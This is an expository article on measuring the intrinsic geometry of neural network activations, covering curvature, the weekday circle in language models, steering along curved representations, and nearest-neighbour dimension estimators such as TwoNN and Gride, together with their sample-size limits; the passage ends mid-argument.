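# Measuring the intrinsic geometry of neural network activation spaces

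## Activations as points on a curved surface

A neural network transforms an input in a series of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, the activation, from which it computes the list at the next layer. If each activation is treated as the coordinates of a point, the activations of many inputs at the same layer form a cloud in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes. Researchers who study the intrinsic geometry of activation spaces try to measure the shape of that cloud: its dimension, its curvature and the distances along it. Their tools come mostly from manifold learning, a branch of statistics for finding curves and surfaces in high-dimensional data. Most of the people who apply these tools to networks work in interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Whether the data follow straight lines matters because much of interpretability relies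 on straight lines in activation space, as do most methods for adjusting a model's behaviour from the inside.

### From prompts to a cloud of points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer. To get a cloud of points, a researcher chooses which prompts to run and which token and layer to read. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 sentence templates like "On Monday, she missed her train" and filled in each of the seven days, which gave 140 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each day's name is a single token in that model. The activation at that token in layer 2 gives one point per prompt, with 4,096 coordinates. The average of a day's 20 points is that day's centroid.

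The cloud depends on the choice of prompts and the position at which one reads the activation. Just before the answer to a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the model is about to output a day, and the seven day names receive about 74% of the predicted next-token probability, compared with 2% at the end of the plain sentences. A cloud from that position reflects the coming answer at least as much as the day in the question.

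Images work in much the same way, with one activation per image. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, a small model learns to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car rolling about in a valley. The activations for images of the car at different positions form a string-like curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

The space around the points is flat by construction, whatever the network has learned. Any list of 4,096 numbers is a point in it, a straight segment joins any two points, and the distance between them is the square root of the summed squared differences. The network's actual activations fill only part of this space, and that part need not be flat. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023), a survey of the statistical methods, uses ethanol to illustrate this. The molecule has nine atoms, so it takes 27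 numbers to give their positions, but two angles of rotation account for most of the ways it changes shape. Its possible shapes form a two-dimensional surface, like the skin of a doughnut, inside a 27-dimensional space. The straight segment between two possible shapes runs mostly through arrangements the molecule cannot take.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer one reason a trained network might represent data along a curve. Much of what a layer does is linear, meaning that it forms weighted sums of its input coordinates. If the network stores a quantity z between 0 and 1 along a single axis, a weighted sum can return only multiples of z. If it also stores z² on a second axis, a weighted sum can return combinations of z and z², and adding higher powers on further axes allows higher polynomials. The points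 (z, z²) lie on a parabola, which is a one-dimensional curve but needs two dimensions to contain it. Adding higher powers produces curves that need more dimensions. The argument shows that curvature would be useful to a network, but not that training produces it for this reason.

### A line, a rolled sheet and a sphere

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space when one zooms in far enough on any of its points. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and a surface is a two-dimensional one. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the manifold. The space that contains the manifold is called the ambient space, and its number of axes is the ambient dimension, which is 4,096 for the weekday sentences above. The tangent space at a point is the flat d-dimensional space that best fits the manifold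 there, such as a line touching a curve or a plane touching a surface.

A metric is a rule that gives a length to every small step in the tangent space, and the rule may vary smoothly from point to point. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. For a manifold inside activation space, the obvious metric is the inherited one, which gives each small step its ordinary Euclidean length in the ambient space. Other metrics are possible, such as one that measures a step by how much it changes the model's output.

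A straight line is the dull case. Its tangent is the same at every point, and geodesic distance agrees with straight-line distance.

Rolling a sheet of paper into a loose scroll can bring two points closer together in space without shortening the path between them along the paper. Two ink dots on neighbouring turns can be a centimetre apart through the air, while the path through the paper goes once around the scroll, which is about 31 centimetres at a radius of 5 centimetres. The tangent plane also turns as one moves around the scroll. *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data* (Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore, 2025) describes extrinsic curvature in terms of this turning, as a measure of how the orientation of the tangent space changes near a point. Rolling the paper does not stretch it, so every line on the sheet keeps its length, and distances measured within the paper cannot distinguish a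 small patch of the scroll from a patch of flat paper. The scroll therefore has extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature.

A surveyor on a sphere could detect its curvature by measuring areas. On a sphere of radius 1, the cap of points within a walking distance of 1 from the north pole has area 2π(1 − cos 1), about 2.89, while a flat disc of radius 1 has area 3.14. Chen and colleagues use this kind of comparison to explain intrinsic curvature, noting that a disc on a sphere has less area than a flat disc of the same radius and a disc on a saddle has more. The difference would remain however the sphere's surface was placed in a larger space, as long as distances within the surface stayed the same. Intrinsic curvature is also why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

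The two kinds of curvature are easiest to confuse on bent curves. One example is the semicircle of radius 1, made up of the points (cos t, sin t) with t from 0 to π. The velocity (−sin t, cos t) has length 1 at every t, so the path from one end to the other has length π, or about 3.14. The chord, the straight segment from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), has length 2. Geodesic distance divided by straight-line distance is therefore π / 2, or about 1.57.

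That ratio indicates only extrinsic curvature. Along the curve, the distance between the points at t = a and t = b is |a − b|, exactly as on a straight piece of wire 3.14 long. Like every one-dimensional manifold, a smooth curve has no intrinsic curvature, however it winds. The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of points. For the two ends of a quarter circle it is 1.57 / 1.41 = 1.11, and for pairs picked at random along the semicircle it averages about 1.08.

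Extrinsic curvature is the kind that matters when working with straight directions in activation space. If the values of a concept lay on a rolled sheet, the sheet would be intrinsically flat, but a straight line through activation space would still lie off it almost everywhere.

### Straight directions and steering

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to straight directions in activation space. Early evidence came from arithmetic on word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction represents gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. That paper describes an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where a feature is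 a property of the input such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Each W is the fixed direction of one feature, and each x is how strongly that feature is present.

The strong version of the claim is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week. They find the weak version much harder to refute, since a failure for one feature or one model doesn't rule out the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind these language models, but that some features follow a direction well enough over a useful range to justify linear methods.

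"Linear" has two meanings here, which Chris Olah separates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. A curved manifold conflicts with the first meaning but may still fit the second. For example, when a feature is represented by a circle of directions, each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. The angle gives the feature's value, such as the day of the week, and the distance along the ray gives its intensity. Olah considers additivity the deeper property because without it researchers would have to rethink how they interpret a network's weights.

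Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In Goodfire's example of the usual method, the steering vector for truthfulness is the average activation for several true statements minus the average for similar false ones. One then multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activation of a new input. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, point out that this method assumes activation space is Euclidean, so that straight lines are the right paths.

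If activations lie on a curved surface, the direction in which a concept increases changes from place to place, because the tangent to the surface changes. A long step along a tangent also leaves the surface and may reach an activation that ordinary inputs never produce. From a point on a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends about 0.005 outside the circle, while a step of 1 ends about 0.41 outside. Curvature therefore matters little for small steps, which is probably part of why linear steering works as often as it does.

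### The circle of weekdays

The day of the week is the best-studied example of a concept that language models represent along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found this curve in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order. The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component tracks intensity, and the circle's radius changes along it,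 so the whole shape resembles a cone.

A circular plot could still come from two ordinary straight features that happen to share a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no shift and rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The coordinates of points on a circle are far from independent, since one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations meet this definition only to a degree, and the weekday cluster scored among the better candidates of the 1,000 clusters the team examined in GPT-2.

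They also tested whether the circle affects the output. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B gave the right day 31 times and Llama 3 8B did so 29 times. They then replaced the starting day's coordinates on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the token's entire activation did.

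When the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, there is no single "one day later" direction. Each step to the next day is rotated 51 degrees from the previous step, so the step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, 1.76 radii from the centre, and on the Wednesday side of Thursday instead of the Friday side. The usual steering method subtracts the average activation over all seven "current days" from the average over all seven "next days", which gives zero because both averages cover the same seven points. A vector from one particular day to another does exist, but the straight segment from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day lies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along such segments can make the output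 jump between days that are not neighbours.

The circle is an idealisation. Modell and colleagues plotted the Mistral data in three dimensions and found that the loop also varies along the third component, which a flat plot hides. A model may also have a circular representation without calculating with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has circular representations of cyclic concepts but answers questions about them with general-purpose base-10 addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This finding is compatible with the intervention results if the circle encodes the starting day or month and another mechanism does the addition, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

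### Finite samples, noise and scale

The seven days of the week give seven centroids, and many different curves can pass through seven points. Gupta and colleagues drew their smooth ring with a cubic spline, a standard method for joining points with a smooth curve. Everything between neighbouring days is therefore interpolated, and the spline doesn't show whether the model ever produces activations there. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation some way towards the next day, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times, but the shifts reached at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. On this evidence, the weekdays look more like seven clusters in a ring than a continuous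 curve. Concepts with many more possible values, such as years or colours, could still have activations all along a curve.

The points also scatter. A network without deliberate randomness returns the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, so the "noise" is variation caused by everything in the prompt that the researcher is not studying, rather than measurement error. Gupta and colleagues examined 32,799 short excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. Within the plane of the ring, the activations for a given day scattered around their centre by 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the final day of every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removes whatever the preceding words contribute equally to all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii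 and seven distinct clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter therefore came from the preceding words, and someone studying context would have good reason to keep it.

The apparent shape of a finite, noisy sample depends on the scale at which one examines it. For example, points might lie along a semicircle of radius 1, each displaced by about 0.05 in a random direction of the ambient space. Among points closer together than 0.05, if there are any, neighbours lie in all directions and the cloud seems to have a very high dimension. Within a distance of 0.3, it looks like a short straight segment, with dimension 1. Over a distance of 2, the bend is visible, and a flat description needs two dimensions. Estimators of dimension, geodesic distance and curvature all work from such samples, so each estimate holds at some scale, which the user sets directly or indirectly, often by choosing how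 many neighbours of each point to include.

More data allow a smaller scale, but the number of points needed rises steeply with the intrinsic dimension d. At the convergence rates that Meila and Zhang quote for nearest-neighbour methods, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 10^((d+4)/3) times as many points, which is 100 times as many for a surface and 100,000 times as many for a manifold of dimension 11. The choice of scale can also greatly affect the result. The weekday data, for example, form a loop as a whole, but at the spacing between neighbouring days they are seven separate clumps. Within a single clump, the remaining variation comes from the sentences around the word, and its dimension is unrelated to the calendar.

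## Counting dimensions from distances to neighbours

As a ball around a data point grows, the number of other data points inside it rises faster when the data has a higher dimension. Most of the dimension estimators that researchers apply to neural networks rely on this fact, and they differ mainly in how many neighbours they use.

### Probability mass in a small ball

Let m(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn activation lies within distance r of a fixed activation x. If the activations spread evenly along a curve, doubling r doubles m(r), because the ball then contains a piece of curve twice as long. On a surface the ball contains a disc, and doubling r quadruples the disc's area. On a d-dimensional manifold the factor is 2^d. For small r, m(r) is close to c·r^d, where c depends on how densely the activations lie near x. The pointwise dimension at x is the exponent in this law:

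d(x) = the limit of log m(r) / log r as r shrinks to 0

The density does not affect the limit, because log m(r) / log r equals d + log c / log r, and the second term goes to zero as log r goes to minus infinity. Curvature does not affect it either, because straight-line and geodesic distances agree more closely as the ball shrinks.

One way to estimate d is to count the sample points in two balls of different radius and compare the counts. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko et al., 2025) describes several estimators of this kind. Counting becomes impractical as d grows. In 20 dimensions, halving the radius divides the expected count by about a million, so if a ball contains all 10,000 activations in a sample, a ball of half the radius contains 0.01 activations on average. Nearest-neighbour estimators instead fix the number of neighbours and measure the distances to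 them.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) assumes that the density of points is constant within a small ball around x. If the k-th nearest neighbour of x lies at distance T_k, the k − 1 nearer neighbours are scattered uniformly and independently inside the ball of radius T_k. The probability that a given one of them lies within a smaller distance t is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, (t / T_k)^d, which does not depend on the unknown density.

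If T is the distance to one of these nearer neighbours, the probability that log(T_k / T) exceeds a value s is e^(−ds). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the average of the logarithms estimates 1/d. Maximum likelihood, which picks the d that makes the observed distances most probable, gives the inverse of that average:

d̂ = (k − 1) / [log(T_k / T₁) + log(T_k / T₂) + … + log(T_k / T_(k−1))]

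With k − 2 in the numerator instead of k − 1, the estimator is unbiased for large samples, and its standard deviation is about d / √(k − 3). For a true dimension of d = 10 and k = 20, that is 2.4, so the estimate at a single activation is rough and has to be combined with many others. Levina and Bickel take the mean of the local estimates. As Binnie and colleagues explain, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later pointed out that if all points share one dimension, maximum likelihood instead averages the inverses of the estimates and inverts the result. Local estimates of 5 and 20 then combine to 8 rather than 12.5. This correction matters most when k is small.

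k must be large enough to keep the variance down, but small enough that the density within the ball is roughly constant and the manifold roughly flat. Levina and Bickel averaged their estimates over k from 10 to 20 throughout. For 1,000 points on a "Swiss roll", a rolled two-dimensional sheet, they obtained an estimated dimension of 2.1.

### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It therefore requires the density to be constant only as far as the second neighbour.

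Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. It lies closer than r₂ / μ with probability μ^(−d). The ratio r₂ / r₁ is therefore at most μ with probability

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), for μ of at least 1

These ratios follow a Pareto distribution. Their median in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, so a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away in high dimensions.

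The logarithm of the ratio again has mean 1/d, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of d from n points is n divided by the sum of the n logarithms. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) presents TwoNN in this form. For example, if three activations have ratios of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20, the natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953 and 0.1823. These add up to 0.3264, so the estimated dimension is 3 / 0.3264, or about 9.2.

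Three points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces n with n − 1 to remove the bias, which lowers the estimate to 6.1. The paper's formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from 1.9 to 22. With 10,000 points, the interval would narrow to about 2% either side of the estimate if the ratios were independent, but they are not quite independent because nearby points share neighbours. The interval also covers only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the density varied strongly within each neighbourhood.

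Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line instead. Rearranging F gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d · log μ, so plotting the left side against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. They discarded the largest 10% of the ratios, which come mostly from isolated points. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the fit to all the ratios estimated the dimension as 6.05, and the trimmed fit estimated it as 22.16. On a Swiss roll, both fits gave 2.01.

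### Farther neighbours and the Gride estimator

TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses only two neighbours. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, computing all three coordinates of each point from a single random number, and then added random noise to each coordinate. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99, although the spiral itself is one-dimensional. As with the noisy semicircle in the previous section, the distances to the nearest neighbours reflect the noise rather than the curve.

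One remedy is to discard data, because with fewer points each point's second neighbour is farther away and the estimate applies at a larger scale. Facco and colleagues recommend computing the dimension on random subsamples of decreasing size and looking for a range of sizes over which the estimate is stable. For a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, and larger samples gave higher values. For images of the digit 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the estimate was stable at 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images, and the full set of 1,032 gave a higher value.

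Gride, the generalised ratios estimator of Denti and colleagues, keeps all the points and uses neighbours farther out, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. The ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches the k-th. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, μ^d is then roughly 2 and d is roughly log 2 / log μ. A typical ratio of 1.10 would indicate about 7.3 dimensions. Under locally constant density, the exact probability density of the ratio is

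f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1)]

where B is the beta function, which here only scales the total probability to 1. Setting k = 1 gives the TwoNN distribution back. For larger k no formula gives the most likely d, but a computer can find it by searching over a single number.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d) at every k, but the spread around it narrows as k grows, which makes different dimensions easier to tell apart. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows this by plotting the distributions for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10 at k = 1, 16 and 256. However, a larger k also requires the density to be constant over a larger region, out to the 2k-th neighbour. In practice, researchers try many values of k and look for a plateau in the estimated dimension, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026)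 does separately for every model and training checkpoint.

### Why principal components give a different answer

Principal component analysis also gives the variance λ along each of its perpendicular directions, and there are two common ways of turning these variances into a dimension. One is to count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance, such as 90%. The other is the participation ratio:

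(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is n if n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. Both measures are linear, so they describe the flat subspace that holds most of the cloud's variance.

For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each of the two coordinates has variance 1/2. Both principal components are needed to reach 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1² / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. A circle is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. With enough points, TwoNN also gives about 1, since each point's nearest neighbours lie along a short, almost straight arc. The table shows that linear measures can be either higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension.

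| Shape, with points spread evenly | Components for 90% of variance | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat strip, 10 long and 1 wide | 1 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 5t, sin 5t) | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Intrinsic dimension is easy to confuse with linear dimension. Levina and Bickel studied a set of computer-generated face images that differ only in lighting and in two angles of pose. Three numbers determine each image, so the intrinsic dimension is at most three, and their estimate of 4.3 is too high. They considered it reasonable because covering the different poses takes more than one "basis" image, but that argument concerns the linear dimension. Facco and colleagues obtained 3.5 on the same face database.

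*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "intrinsic dimensionality" for a quantity computed from principal components, which is a linear measure in the sense used here. This quantity's profile across layers for Chinese text correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with the profiles for English text, but its values may still differ greatly from what TwoNN would give for the same activations.

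### Layer profiles in image classifiers

A layer profile plots an estimated quantity against depth in the network. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for profiles of dimension in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For each network, they took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension for each category and averaged the results.

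Nearly all the profiles had a hunchback shape. In the 13 VGG and ResNet networks, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 (the layer's position divided by the number of layers), then fell towards the output. The ambient dimension was far higher, often 100,000 or more in the earlier layers. This is not a problem in itself, because TwoNN uses only the distances between points, which don't change when the points are placed in a larger space.

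In the last hidden layer, just before the output, Ansuini and colleagues found dimensions from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, using about 2,000 images from all categories. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error rate. Within the ResNet family the correlation was 0.99, though over only five networks. They concluded that good classifiers compress images onto low-dimensional manifolds and that the degree of compression can serve as a proxy for generalisation.

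Two controls link the falling part of the profile to learning. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the profile was nearly flat. In a small network that had memorised MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, the dimension rose through the second half of the network instead of falling.

Ansuini and colleagues also argue that the manifolds are curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. To check whether a bias in TwoNN caused the gap, they generated a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the activations. TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for this cloud, and that estimate kept growing with the sample size, while the estimate for the real activations was stable. The activations therefore do not fill a flat region of 200 dimensions. A continuous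 curved surface would explain this, but so would many separate low-dimensional clumps with their centres scattered in many directions, much as the seven weekday clusters together span a plane.

The rise in the early layers needs a different explanation, because a layer computes its activations from the previous layer's and so cannot add true degrees of freedom. Ansuini and colleagues propose that raw images vary most in features irrelevant to the label, such as overall brightness, and that these stretch the cloud into a thin shape with a low measured dimension. Once the early layers remove these features, variation in the other directions raises the measured dimension. To test this, they added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image. The measured dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, and a network trained on the altered images developed a hunchback that the original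 network lacked. This shows that the mechanism can produce a hunchback, but it is still an open question whether it accounts for peaks above 100 on ImageNet.

The position of the peak depends on the data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six VGG and ResNet architectures to distinguish two classes of image in each of 11 datasets, and applied the maximum-likelihood estimator with k = 20. On average, the dimension peaked at a relative depth of 0.57 for ordinary photographs and digits and 0.35 for medical scans. They infer that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier. But the peak positions for the two groups overlap a good deal, with the peak at 0.40 for both ImageNet and three of the seven medical datasets.

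Konz and Mazurowski also found that the peak dimension was roughly double the dimension of the raw images, with a correlation of 0.89 across datasets. Their ImageNet networks peaked at about 39, compared with 100 to 120 in the earlier study. The estimator, number of images and training task all differed, so absolute values from separate studies are hard to compare even when the curves of dimension across layers have similar shapes.

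### Expansion and compression in transformers

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes that every layer of a transformer has the same ambient dimension, which makes layers easier to compare. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in two families of transformers: ESM-2 models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT models, which learn to predict the next pixel of an image. They averaged the activations over all positions in the sequence to get one point per protein or image. In a separate test, this averaging lowered the estimates but kept the shape of the profile across layers.

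For about 25,000 proteins, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at roughly 20, 25 and 32 in ESM-2 models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. The plateau was much the same in all three models, although their ambient dimensions ranged from 480 to 2,560. It also roughly agrees with earlier estimates of 6 to 12 from comparing protein sequences without a neural network. For 90,000 ImageNet images, the intrinsic dimension in the three iGPT models peaked at 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network. The two larger models had a second, shallower peak after that.

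Valeriani and colleagues then looked for the layers that represent meaning most clearly. They computed the share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours that were remote relatives, with a similar structure but a very different sequence. The share was about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, the share of neighbours with the same ImageNet label was also highest near the minimum, reaching 0.35 in the largest iGPT model.

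The team compares the network to an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. On this reading, the first layers expand the data, the middle layers compress it into an abstract form, and the last layers decode that form into specific amino acids or pixels. This suggests that, when labels are scarce, the layer to use is the one where the dimension reaches a local minimum after the first peak.

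These stages appeared one at a time during training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the early peak appeared within the first 10,000 steps, and the plateau fell to low values mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. In the largest iGPT model, the second peak appeared last. Both models had nearly flat profiles before training, so the peaks come from learning rather than the architecture.

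### A high-dimensional phase in language models

The early results on text were less simple. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks and two minima in intrinsic dimension across the layers, although sentences with the same sentiment were still most often neighbours at the first minimum. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) then studied five language models on three text datasets and found a distinct stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension in every case.

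They report that this phase contains the first activations that amount to a full linguistic analysis of the input and the first that transfer usefully to other tasks, and that its activations can be used to predict those of other language models. They also report that models in which the phase begins earlier are better at predicting text. Five models are too few to separate the effect of an early start from other differences between the models, such as their training data.

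Cheng and colleagues thus associate abstraction with high dimension, while the protein and image results associate it with the low dimension that follows a peak. The findings are partly compatible, because information can be extractable before it determines which activations lie closest together. The language result concerns where abstract information first becomes usable, while the protein and image results concern where it is most prominent among near neighbours. Even so, dimension alone does not indicate how abstract a layer is.

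Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, relate the profile to brain scans. Activations from a model's middle layers are known to predict a listener's brain responses to speech or text better than activations from its output layers. They found that layers that predict these responses better also tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension. They interpret the first part of the network as a composition phase, in which the model builds larger meanings out of words, and report that this phase takes up fewer layers as training continues. The evidence is correlational, and they describe the link to composition as initial.

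Later work has reproduced the mid-network peak itself. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last-token activations from five separate batches of 100-word Wikipedia passages (10,000 per batch). All the models had a peak in their middle layers, and the OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had another near the output. The intrinsic dimension was always orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension, which exceeded 3,500 in every model.

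*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks between about 19 and 22 for all six smaller models, although their ambient dimensions range from 768 to 2,048. Ansuini and colleagues treat TwoNN values above about 20 as lower bounds, because the method underestimates higher dimensions when data is limited. Some of the agreement between the six models could therefore be due to this underestimation.

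## Whether dimension estimates track the true dimension

TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator work only if a point's nearest neighbours are close to it. A few thousand activations are enough for a curve or a surface, but no realistic number is enough for a manifold with dozens of dimensions, so its estimated dimension comes out too low. More seriously, the estimates may not even rise and fall with the true dimension from one layer to the next.

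### Neighbours that are far away

If 10,000 points are scattered evenly through a d-dimensional unit cube, a smaller cube inside it contains one point on average when its volume is 1/10,000, which makes its side 10,000^(−1/d). That side is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.63 in 20. In 100 dimensions it is 0.91, so a neighbourhood of this size spans 91% of the range of every coordinate. Reducing the side to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take 10^20 points.

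Neighbourhoods this large run past the edges of the data, which lowers the estimate. For example, take the point at 0.3 on a segment from 0 to 1. The part of the segment within 0.2 of it has length 0.4. Doubling the radius to 0.4 should double this to 0.8, but the segment stops at 0, so the length is 0.7. The growth exponent is then log(0.7 / 0.4) / log 2 = 0.81 instead of 1. If the same happens along every axis of a 100-dimensional cube, a cube-shaped neighbourhood gives an exponent of 81.

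Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured estimator bias on uniform samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, where the maximum-likelihood estimate was again far too low. In very small neighbourhoods, expected simplex skewness, which uses the angles between neighbours, also underestimated the dimension, while a third method overestimated it. The paper's main experiments use 1,000 neighbours, well outside the unstable range.

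### Limits on sample size

Physicists met this problem when they estimated the dimension of attractors, the sets on which chaotic systems settle. *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations* (Smith, 1988) derives a minimum sample size from the effects of the data's edges at large scales and the gaps between neighbouring points at small scales. *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992) gives a limit for the correlation dimension, the exponent with which the number of pairs of points closer than some distance grows with that distance.

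N points form about N²/2 pairs. If the cloud has dimension d, the share of pairs closer than a fraction ρ of its diameter is roughly ρ^d. Ignoring constant factors, a sample contains such pairs only if N²ρ^d is at least 1, so the largest dimension one can estimate is

d_max = 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021), a review of these methods, restates the limit with ρ = 0.1. At that value, 10,000 points allow dimensions up to 8, 500 points allow about 5, and a dimension of 20 would need 10 billion points. The limit depends heavily on ρ. Allowing distances up to half the diameter raises the limit for 10,000 points from 8 to about 27, but points that far apart are hardly neighbours.

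Researchers disagree on exactly how many points are needed. Hong and Hong (1994), in *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, give a stricter formula that requires more than 800,000 points for a dimension of 8. The review's own tests are broadly consistent with Eckmann and Ruelle's limit, and it describes as too pessimistic another strict rule that requires 63,095 points for a dimension of 7.

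TwoNN has no fixed ρ and returns a number for any sample, so the dimensions above 100 that Ansuini and colleagues obtained from 500 images do not violate the limit. But if those estimates are roughly right, they describe how distances grow across a large part of the cloud rather than the manifold's local geometry.

### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Researchers often defend underestimates of dimension as lower bounds. They argue that if the bias is consistent, a layer with a higher estimate still has a higher dimension, so the layer profile remains meaningful. Schulte and Rügamer try to show that the bias cannot be consistent.

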